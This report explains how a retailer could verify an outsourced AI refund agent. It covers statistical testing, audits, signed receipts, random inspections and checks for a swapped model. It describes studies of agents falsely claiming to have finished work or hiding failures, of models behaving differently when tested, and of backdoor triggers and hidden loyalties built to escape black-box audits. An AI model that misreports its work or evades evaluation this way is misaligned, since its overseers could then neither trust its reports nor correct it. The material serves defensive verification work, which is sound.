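If the agent is right exactly 95% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 4 ≈ 1, so the tester can't expect to gain. If the agent is right more often, the tester can expect to lose. By Ville's inequality, a tester who starts with $1 has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching $20 if the vendor is honest, however long the testing runs. The false-alarm rate stays at most 5% even if the tester switches from coats to shoes halfway through because the agent looks weak on shoes. Three wrong decisions in nine claims are enough to reach $20, since 4³ × 0.84⁶ is about 22.

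Zhou and colleagues tried such tests on a language-model system that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated tester that learned from each result moved towards the weak categories without advance information about which they were. In simulations, a tester given the weak spot in advance could reject the claim of good performance after 15 to 25 observations.

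Passing an agent takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues define a pass as evidence against the tester's claim that it can find a weak category within a set number of tests. They prove that no valid procedure can do better than chance at declaring a pass before all those tests have been run. A pass also applies only to that tester's search. In the simulations, testers with poor search strategies often passed systems that had a real weakness.

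A tester may also want to know how likely the next claim is to reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this probability that stays valid no matter when testing stops. In a trial on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took an average of 3,045 randomly drawn sessions to bring the bound below 10%. When an automatic labeller did most of the checking, the number of verified labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

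Li, Hays and colleagues can also correct for a mix of test tasks that differs from real use, as long as the tester knows how much more or less often each task occurs in the tests. They concede that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from failures too rare to observe if a single failure could do unlimited damage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns against reading statistical certificates for agents as unconditional safety claims, because the certificates depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test.

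### Triggers that rarely occur in tests

One of those assumptions is that test claims resemble real ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the damage when they do not. The calculation compares a safe agent with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on inputs with some feature, the trigger. It uses four quantities:

- m is the number of tests.
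- ε is the highest probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the lowest probability that a real input contains it.
- L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A passive tester draws all m inputs from a fixed test distribution and then estimates the agent's risk in use. Srivastava proves that any estimation method has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two agents.

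The trigger need not be malicious. Suppose the unsafe agent wrongly decides every claim about a gift, where the customer is not the buyer, and gets everything else right. Gifts make up 5% of the retailer's claims, but the people writing the tests rarely think of them, so only one test claim in 10,000 involves a gift. Then δ = 0.05, ε = 0.0001 and L = 1. After 1,000 tests the bound is (0.05/4) × 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.0113. In a month of 10,000 claims, the safe agent gets none wrong and the unsafe agent gets 500 wrong. For at least one of the two agents, the tester's estimate of that number will be off by at least 113 on average.

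With 30,000 tests the bound falls to about six claims a month, because by then the tester has probably tested a gift. If the test set contains no gifts, ε is zero and the bound stays at 125 claims however many tests the platform runs. A better sample would help, and a retailer with records of past claims can draw one.

An adaptive tester chooses each input based on earlier answers. For this case, Srivastava scatters the trigger over all possible inputs as if at random, so earlier answers don't help the tester find it. Every query then hits the trigger with probability ε, and the error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers, this bound is 0.0000225, or about a fifth of a claim per month. The bound is small because a randomly scattered trigger is as rare in use as in tests, so it doesn't do the retailer much harm.

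A separate result in the same work does give a trigger that is practically absent from tests but present in every real input. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function f, which anyone who knows it can compute quickly but only the holder of a secret can reverse. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the trigger is present when f(π) = x. Whoever prepares the real inputs holds the secret and can find a matching π for every x. A tester who picks both parts at random has practically no chance of a match, and no efficient tester without the secret can tell the unsafe model from a safe one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The result fails if the tester can compute f, because the tester could then produce the trigger by choosing any π and setting x to f(π).

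In the refund case, the platform prepares the inputs, so the vendor can't put a code into every claim before the platform sends it. The vendor's harness could add a code on the way to the model, but it would first have to distinguish real claims from tests. Otherwise, the vendor would need customers who know the code, and the failure would affect only their claims. Srivastava's constructions, like the filter-defeating models of Ball and colleagues, are worst cases, and Srivastava states that they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. However, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that models deliberately trained to have hidden loyalties, which appeared only under narrow conditions, escaped detection in black-box audits by testers who did not know whom the loyalty served.

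### Where more queries can replace access

Auditors often ask to look inside the model, and vendors often refuse. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors gain from such access and whether more queries or more computing power could replace it. They trained small neural networks as automatic auditors and varied the networks' access to the model, the number of queries they could make, and their size. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's answer. The next level added a numerical score or word probabilities, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, from the output back towards the input.

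| Audit task | Models audited | Gain from more queries | Gain from deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with a moderately large auditor | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect answers that the developer took from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | None if the auditor sees only answers | AUROC rises by 0.08 with the score, then by 0.06 and 0.05 with the last and first hidden layers |
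| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, by 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, by 0.01 or less with each further one |

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random bad case a higher suspicion score than a random good one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

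In the first task, more queries made up almost completely for the lack of access. A gap between two groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. Using a larger auditor also cut the error on this task by 0.02 to 0.10.

In the second task, the developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input from the opposite class. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50 no matter how large it was or how many queries it made. It would have had to learn the audited model to notice that an answer came from a different input.

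Lie detection fell in between. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the auditors reached 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. The results varied by model, though, and for Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. Auditors with the most access and data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie in their training data but only 0.67 on other kinds. A retailer that trained a lie detector on one vendor's agent couldn't assume it would work on new kinds of lies or another vendor's model.

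The first task is the most relevant to the retailer, which can check for unequal treatment from outside if it can run enough test claims. It could send the torn coat claim twice, changing only the customer's name, and repeat this with many other claims. Because an agent may answer the same claim differently each time, the retailer also needs pairs with identical names for comparison. If decisions differ in 2% of the same-name pairs and 6% of the different-name pairs, the names probably matter. If no decisions differ in 300 different-name pairs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share of such pairs that would get different decisions.

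It is less clear that the second task applies to refunds. A vendor could save money by copying its answer from a similar claim, but a refund agent usually gives a written reason with its yes or no, so the retailer has more to check. Goyal and colleagues used classifiers with only five input features in the first two tasks, so their exact figures should not carry over to language-model agents.

### Comparing the Agent Card with the agent

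The vendor's own description of an agent is a convenient source of tests. AgentTrust, the auditing software that Red Hat illustrated with its weather agent, reads the skills on an Agent Card and writes three kinds of request. Some fall within the declared skills, such as a question about the weather in Paris. Others fall clearly outside them, such as a request to schedule a meeting. The third kind, near misses, use the vocabulary of a declared skill but ask for something the skill doesn't cover, such as how much snow fell in Boston last winter. Red Hat found that violations cluster among the near misses.

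A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well the agent kept to its declared role. If the auditor can also read the agent's runtime records, AgentTrust notes which tools the agent uses on requests within its role and takes these as the normal pattern. It then adjusts the scores:

- Using an undeclared tool in any test reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero.
- Using a declared tool on a request outside the agent's role halves the score for that reply.
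- Answering a request within the role without the usual tools sets the score for that reply to zero, because the agent has probably answered from the model's memory instead of looking anything up.

For the refund agent, a near miss might be a customer who wants to exchange the torn coat for a larger one, or who wants the price difference refunded after a sale. The retailer can score only the replies if it has message-only access. Action-visible access also lets it see when the agent grants a refund without looking up the order, because that lookup would go through the retailer's own tool.

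Red Hat acknowledges gaps in the approach. The judging model may share the agent's weaknesses, and an agent could learn to write replies that score well regardless of quality. AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, and its normal pattern is unreliable for agents with dozens of rarely used tools. Tests based on the card also cover only what the vendor declared. The card need not include a $200 limit or a 24-hour deadline, so the retailer has to write tests for its own rules.

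### Test claims that look like ordinary claims

If the vendor or its model can recognise tests, good results may show only how the agent behaves when tested. For example, a test request to schedule a meeting would stand out among refund claims. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions during official tests.

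Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the value of realistic inputs at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared how often the model misbehaved in these replies with how often it misbehaved after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

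When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For kinds involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, they were right 92% of the time, while prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time. The new models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in the replayed conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

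Williams and colleagues made their largest error on one form of misbehaviour, which they predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 but measured at 35.2 after release, about 21 times as many. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which is a warning for anyone testing agents with tools. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

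The retailer can apply the method to its own past claims by replacing names and addresses, slightly changing the details of each complaint, and mixing the test claims with the day's real ones. The order system must contain matching test orders, because an order number with no record would reveal the test. Payments must go to accounts the retailer controls. An organisation without such records can start from public data, since Williams and colleagues got weaker but still useful predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

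### Results expire when the agent changes

These tests describe the agent as it was when tested. The vendor may later rewrite the agent's instructions or rent a different model without having to update the Agent Card. According to *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), past records support conclusions about an agent only if everything else stays the same, and an undeclared change to a tool, to the software that serves the model or to the model behind a fixed name makes those records unrepresentative.

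This limits how much a platform can learn by testing for longer. A retailer that runs 1,000 test claims a month needs 30 months to collect 30,000, and can combine the results only if the agent didn't change in that time. If the vendor updates it every month, the retailer never gets below the bound for 1,000 tests, about 0.3% or 30 wrong decisions a month. Several customers of the same vendor could lower the bound by pooling their tests of one version. A platform that can't reliably tell when the model has changed is better off spreading its tests over time than running them all before signing the contract.

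A test result can also become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for auditing throughout a system's life because users and data change after release. Customers might discover that the agent approves any claim with a certain phrase, or start sending AI-generated photographs of damage. Test claims drawn from last year's traffic would contain neither. In Srivastava's terms, each would be a trigger with a small ε and a growing δ. Checking samples of the agent's real decisions can catch such shifts earlier.

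### Smaller tasks need fewer tests

The pessimistic results concern agents that accept almost any input. A refund agent does a narrower job, and the platform can narrow it further. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists eight assumptions behind conventional testing, including that testers can specify the inputs in advance and that the system exchanges data with a fixed, bounded set of tools and services. General-purpose agents make both assumptions harder to meet, but the platform can largely restore the first by controlling what it sends the agent.

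If the platform sends the agent only a form with ten product categories, five reasons for the complaint, five price bands and a box to tick for a receipt, there are 10 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 500 possible claims. The platform can test each of them 60 times with 30,000 tests, and a clean record bounds the failure rate for each kind of claim at about 5%. The tests cover every combination of entries, so none can serve as an untested trigger. The form also has no room for secret codes of the kind Srivastava describes.

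An agent restricted this way can't read the complaint or see the torn lining in the photograph. It has so little to judge that the retailer might as well use fixed rules and save the vendor's fee. A less drastic restriction keeps the photograph and the complaint but removes whatever the decision doesn't need, such as the customer's name and address. This reduces the number of possible inputs, but there are still too many to test them all.

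Even when the platform restricts an agent's inputs, the vendor's server still has other information, such as the date. An agent that behaves well until 1 December and then approves everything would pass every test in November. As long as the agent's behavior doesn't change, 3,000 clean tests suggest at most about ten wrong refunds a month. These would total at most about $2,000, because the platform's refund tool can enforce both the $200 limit and one refund per order. In case the behavior does change, the tool can enforce a limit on total refunds per day, which is also a safety property.

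With such limits in place, the platform can give the agent more freedom as the evidence accumulates. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a sandbox with few permitted actions and adding complexity only as far as trust in the controls allows. They also suggest injecting faults, such as delayed responses and contradictory tool results, to see whether the system contains them. The retailer could begin with refunds of up to $20 on a few product categories and raise the limit after each clean batch of tests. If the vendor announced a new model, the limit would return to $20 until the new version passed the same tests.

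## How can a platform check that reported work was done?

Tests show how an agent usually behaves, but not whether it did the work on a particular claim. For the torn coat, the platform receives the message "Photograph examined, lining torn, $140 refunded." The retailer wants to know whether the vendor's agent sent it, whether the examination and the payment took place, and whether a refund was the right decision.

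If the vendor digitally signs its reports, the retailer can later prove that a report came from the vendor and has not been altered, but the vendor can still sign a false report. An outside witness to the signed report adds little more than a date. Gillin (2026), in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents*, describes software that keeps signed records of dealings between companies' agents, with a public witness that confirms a record existed by a certain time. The startup's verification service does not certify that the reported outcomes occurred or that the records are complete.

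Signed reports are more useful as evidence when they conflict. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for supply chains, lets any observer prove that two signed claims contradict each other. This would expose a vendor that signed both "refund paid" and "refund refused" for one order, but it cannot catch a vendor that lies consistently, such as one that always claims to have examined photographs it never opened.

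### Agents that report work they did not do

False reports of completed work are common even when nobody intends to deceive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed what the agent had done. In the retail tasks, agents failed 895 times out of 4,029, and in 47% of those failures the agent claimed success in its last message. About one retail task in ten therefore ended with a false claim, such as one about a return request that did not exist.

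Newer models have the same problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on twelve models by asking them to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the reviews demanding, so these rates do not carry over to short tasks like refund claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions.

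Agents also make false reports when something obstructs their work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents simple tasks with obstacles and found that all of them sometimes hid failures or claimed operations they had not performed. A refund agent that can't open the customer's photograph might do the same.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a platform should focus most of its checks on claims of success.

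Asking another model to read the report was an unreliable check in Advani's tests. None of the five models tried as judges scored above 0.65 AUROC, even when given the full task specification. They treated confident closing words as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs reached 0.83.

Yang and colleagues had more success with a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It reached 93% on a score that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. Simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims scored about 13 points lower, so some of the improvement over Advani's older judges probably comes from the newer model. However, the detector needs the record of the agent's tool calls, which a platform that sees only messages doesn't have.

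### Looking up the payment

In the strongest check, the platform looks up the result in the system of record, here the payment ledger, rather than using the agent's report as evidence. For the coat, it searches for a $140 payment for that order, made after the claim arrived, to the card used for the purchase. If it compared only the amount, it could mistake another customer's refund for this one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns of a similar error on the web, where an agent can make the visible page look right while changing the wrong account. It recommends deciding, before the task starts, where the evidence will come from.

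Ten thousand database lookups a month cost almost nothing, and independent checks may also make false claims rarer. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. But telecom tasks differ from retail tasks in other ways too, and Advani says more environments with independent checks are needed to isolate the cause.

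The check fails if the agent can write to the ledger, or if the retailer gets its copy of the ledger from the vendor. It also covers only the payment, because the ledger doesn't record whether the agent examined the photograph. A refused claim leaves no entry, even if the refusal was wrong, so the retailer can't use the ledger to tell a careful refusal from one the agent made without reading the complaint.

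### Receipts from the party that acted

If the agent pays through the vendor's payment processor, the retailer may have no ledger to read. It could instead ask for a receipt signed by the processor, which carried out the payment and knows whether it went through. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol for this called Sello. Applied to the refund, it would work as follows:

1. The agent calls the processor and presents an access token that contains the retailer's public encryption key.
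2. The processor makes the payment and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response. A hash is a short code computed from data, which changes if the data changes.
3. The processor encrypts the receipt so that only the retailer can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
4. The retailer finds the receipt in the log, checks the signature and decrypts it.

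The vendor cannot forge the receipt because it doesn't have the processor's signing key. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to the log, so receipts for 10,000 refunds would take under five seconds of computing. To confirm the amount, the retailer would also need a copy of the request to compare with the hash, unless the processor adds the amount as an extra field.

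Figuera lists several ways the protocol can fail. The processor may collude with the vendor, or the log may return ten receipts when it holds twenty. An agent that never calls a participating service leaves no receipts. The retailer can treat a missing receipt for a reported payment as a missing payment, but this doesn't help with unreported actions, such as sending the customer's photograph to another firm. The largest obstacle is that services have to choose to issue receipts, and none did as of Figuera's May 2026 draft.

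How far a platform can trust a signed record of an agent's work depends on who signed it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime signs a receipt for every tool call. The model can't read the signing key, so the vendor can catch any calls its model invents. But the vendor controls the runtime and could sign false receipts itself.

Receipts are less direct evidence of work when a vendor subcontracts it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a framework for agents that hire other agents, in which each party checks the work of the one it hired and passes the signed results up the chain. The retailer would check the vendor's work and the vendor's evidence that it had checked its subcontractor. The retailer couldn't tell from the signed results alone whether the vendor's check was thorough.

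### Tests that cost less than the task

Some work is much easier to check than to do. Writing a program may take hours, while running its tests takes seconds. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that a platform should delegate a task only if it can verify the result reliably, and should otherwise split the task until it can verify each part. *DelegateEval* (2026), an evaluation of platforms for personal service agents, concludes from this that whoever divides up the work must plan in advance how to show that it was completed.

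A refund claim can be separated fairly well into parts that code can check and parts that it can't. For every claim, a few lines of code can use the retailer's own records to check whether the order exists, whether the return period has expired and whether the customer paid $140, but no formula can determine whether the lining is torn.

The platform can still easily test whether the agent looked at the photograph. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files they gave to agents. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time if they had not. Agents that had read those lines were about 46 times as likely to report the defect, so a report was strong evidence of reading.

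The retailer could print a random four-digit code in the margin of each photograph and require the agent to return it. An agent that hadn't opened the file would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. But a vendor could extract the code with simple text-recognition software and never assess the coat. A question about the lining's colour would be harder to answer this way, and the retailer could check the reply against its product catalogue, as long as the agent couldn't look it up there too.

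### When a second agent agrees

For judgments such as whether the lining is torn, the platform can give the same claim to a second vendor's agent and send disagreements to an employee. This roughly doubles the fee, not counting the cost of reviewing disagreements. The benefit depends on how often both agents make the same mistake.

Suppose each agent decides 5% of the 10,000 claims wrongly, and every claim has one right answer, grant or refuse.

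| Share of the first agent's errors that the second repeats | Claims both get wrong | Disagreements to review | Chance that an agreed decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as expected if errors are independent | 25 | 950 | 99.7% |
| 60% | 300 | 400 | 96.9% |
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 95% |

In the last row, the retailer pays twice and learns nothing. Two vendors that rent the same model could come close to this, because both would make the model's mistakes about torn linings. Their instructions may differ enough that they sometimes disagree, but the retailer can't assume so. An Agent Card also doesn't have to show that the vendors use the same model.

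Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. With better models, the retailer may therefore see fewer mistakes but have less reason to trust the models' agreement.

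*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. That sample is too small for firm conclusions, and neither study measured errors on refunds.

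A second agent's answer can still help, but agents sometimes make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on whether independently written programs fail independently. They collected 48 versions of a missile-defence program from coding agents and ran each on the same one million inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if errors were independent. Agents from different companies had made the same geometry mistake, and some failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

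When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a few very bad versions. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three. A retailer could likewise expect a second agent to catch the first one's unusual errors, but not a shared misreading of an unclear refund rule. To prevent that misreading, rewriting the rule would cost less than hiring a third agent.

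### Three hundred random inspections

People can check what the other methods miss, but reading every claim would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so they can inspect a random sample instead. Suppose 1% of the month's 10,000 refund decisions rest on invented evidence, such as a receipt that no customer sent. If an employee inspects 300 random decisions, the chance that none of the 300 rests on invented evidence is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one that does is about 95%.

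At ten minutes each, the inspections take 50 hours. They cover real decisions, so the retailer need not worry that the agent recognised a test. The platform has to draw the sample after the agent has answered, because a vendor that knew which claims the retailer would inspect could take more care with them.

On average, the sample would contain about three of the 100 bad decisions, and it would not identify the others. It would also give only a rough estimate of how many there are. If the employee finds exactly three, the month's total could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 290. If the employee finds none, there may still be as many as 100. If the month had only ten bad decisions, 300 inspections would have about a 26% chance of finding any.

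These figures also depend on the employee recognising every fabrication. If half of them look genuine, the chance of finding at least one in the original example falls from 95% to 78%. Comparing the agent's evidence with the customer's original message helps to expose them, and for a few claims the retailer could ask the customer to send back the coat. With a contractual penalty for false reports, checking even a small sample could deter them, but it would not identify bad decisions that nobody inspected.

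### Two rivals and a referee

Computer scientists have long studied how someone with little computing power can check the work of someone with much more. In an interactive proof, the weaker party asks randomly chosen questions. Suppose a colour-blind buyer doubts a seller's claim that two otherwise identical scarves have different colours. The buyer hides the scarves, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the seller whether they have changed places. If the scarves are the same colour, the seller can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row.

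Cryptographers have extended this idea to proofs that a computer ran a given program correctly, which could include the program that runs a particular model. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

Their alternative uses two competing providers and a referee with little computing power:

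1. Both providers run the same program on the same input. If their results match, the client accepts the result.
2. If the results differ, each provider sends the referee hashes of its intermediate results.
3. The referee finds the first point where the hashes differ.
4. The referee repeats only the step that led there and rejects any provider whose result was wrong.

The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, even when the client doesn't know which one. Verde narrows disputes about a neural network to a single operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The whole arrangement requires at least twice as much computation as running the program once, but less than ten times as much. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that one provider is honest and design payments under which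 two self-interested providers both do best by computing correctly.

These checks all require a precisely specified program. Two honest providers must get the same result down to the last bit, which ordinary hardware does not guarantee because different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Arun and colleagues had to write software that keeps the order the same, which made a model with one billion parameters run about 60% slower.

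Refund decisions are much less precisely specified. Two vendors use different instructions and perhaps different models, so their agents don't run the same program. Both agents may read the claim honestly and still disagree about whether a loose seam counts as a tear. The referee then has no step it can repeat to show which agent is wrong.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) comes closer to the retailer's problem with a method for choosing the more accurate of two models. In one version, the client draws a sample of cases and asks two rivals to report each model's answers and the correct answers. If their reports differ, the client checks one disputed entry itself and relies on the rival that got it right. One check is enough because an honest rival's entries are all correct.

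The retailer could try this with two vendors competing for its contract and settle a disputed entry by examining the coat. But the guarantee assumes that every case has a correct answer and that an honest vendor knows it. When a tear is borderline, a single check could discredit an honest vendor. *Intelligent AI Delegation* expects disagreements over subjective tasks even when the criteria are detailed, and proposes panels of people or agents to resolve them. Even without the guarantee, the retailer can narrow a dispute by asking both agents to list their reasons in order. An employee can then start with the first point on which they differ, which may be as simple as the date on a receipt.

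### Proofs about the physical world

No computation can establish from the vendor's data alone whether the coat's lining was torn on arrival. Researchers are still trying to use cryptography for claims about physical goods. Their main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. *OreProof* (2026) applies such proofs to the origin of minerals, and *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) applies them to calculations of carbon footprints. A supplier could prove that its recorded emissions are below a limit without disclosing them. But the proof would still be valid if somebody had entered false readings at the start. *ECO/CPO-DAG* calls this the oracle problem and says that its own design does not solve it.

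A new British centre is working on this problem. *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* (Kleppmann, 2026) introduced it in October 2026 as a collaboration between the University of Cambridge, a nonprofit, a research lab and a startup. The centre has an initial £2.4 million from ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and belongs to a programme with a budget of nearly £50 million, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*.

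CCTI's example is a manufacturer's agent that wants to buy from an unknown supplier. The supplier's agent makes claims about its production, emissions and finances, but the records behind them are confidential. The centre's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes plans for mechanisms that tie data to its source, and for proofs that combine such data into evidence without disclosing it. The centre hypothesises that this will let agents reach agreements they otherwise could not, but it has announced no results so far, only aims. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) likewise asked research teams to develop new ways for agents to establish trust in physical facts, in projects lasting 3 to 18 months.

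For the torn coat, the photograph would have to come from something like a camera that signs its pictures. The signature could show that the photograph came from that camera and was unedited, and a proof could show that the vendor's software had processed that exact file. The retailer still wouldn't know whether the lining tore in the parcel or after the customer had worn the coat for a week.

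## Can text responses show which model is being served?

If a vendor moves its refund agent to a cheaper model, the agent may still answer every claim on time and decide most of them correctly. But it may make worse decisions on difficult claims, and the retailer's earlier tests no longer apply to it. Model substitution is therefore worth detecting even if no single decision looks wrong.

The savings can be large. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write. Suppose the agent makes ten model calls per claim, each with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The vendor would then pay $3,000 for a month of 10,000 claims with Sol, or $150 with Luna.

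Substitution can happen without deliberate fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider may redirect requests because the named model is overloaded. The vendor may itself be deceived if it rents the model through a relay, a service that resells access to other companies' models. The substitute might be an older release, a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores the named model's weights less precisely to save memory and computation.

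### Equal distributions of answers

Models choose words partly at random, so one model can give two different answers to the same claim, and two models can give the same answer. Cai and colleagues therefore state the question in terms of probabilities. Let P_named(y | x) be the probability that the named model answers prompt x with text y, and P_served(y | x) the same probability for whatever the vendor serves. The test starts from the hypothesis that the vendor is honest:

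P_served(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every prompt x that the user might send.

If the named model and the substitute have different output distributions for some prompts, a dishonest vendor can shrink the difference by substituting only part of the time. If it uses the substitute for a share ρ of requests, the user receives answers from the mixture (1 − ρ)P_named + ρP_substitute.

For the refund agent, x is everything the model receives, including the vendor's instructions, which the retailer can't read. Most of the tests are designed for direct access to a model, where the tester writes the prompt. The tests differ in what the tester needs for comparison, and some don't work for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

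| Method | What the tester needs | Works for closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | A list of model names | Yes |
| Text classifier | Thousands of texts from each candidate model | Yes |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Answers from the genuine model to the same prompts | Yes, through the official service |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The model's weights and a computer that can run it | No |
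| Knowledge-boundary fingerprint | Access to the official service | Yes |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights and a computer that can run it | No |

### Names and writing styles

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their quantised copies 500 times each. The answers contained at most a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Direct questions about a model's size or quantisation succeeded less than 5% of the time. A vendor can also change the answer with one instruction. When the researchers told three of the models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the method became much less accurate, although some models still occasionally named their real developer. An honest vendor may well give its refund agent a similar instruction so that it uses a product name.

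Text classifiers can distinguish some models by their writing style. Earlier classifiers distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. The retailer could use a classifier to detect that a vendor had replaced Llama with Mistral, but not that it had compressed Llama.

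Benchmark scores have the same weakness. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. A vendor can also recognise public benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Average similarity

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two collections of answers. For a similarity measure k, its square is

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

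where E is an average, a and a′ are random answers from the named model, and b and b′ are random answers from the vendor. If the two sources are the same, answers resemble each other as much across the collections as within them, and the result is zero. With real samples it is rarely exactly zero, so the tester shuffles the answers between the collections many times and checks how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one.

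Suppose the named model grants a borderline claim 80% of the time and a substitute grants it 60% of the time. Let k be 1 if two decisions match and 0 if they don't. Two decisions by the named model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two by the substitute with probability 0.52, and one by each with probability 0.56. MMD² is then 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the vendor uses the substitute for only 20% of requests, its overall grant rate is 76%, and MMD² falls by a factor of 25, to 0.0032. In general, substituting a share ρ of the answers gives ρ² times the MMD² of substituting all of them.

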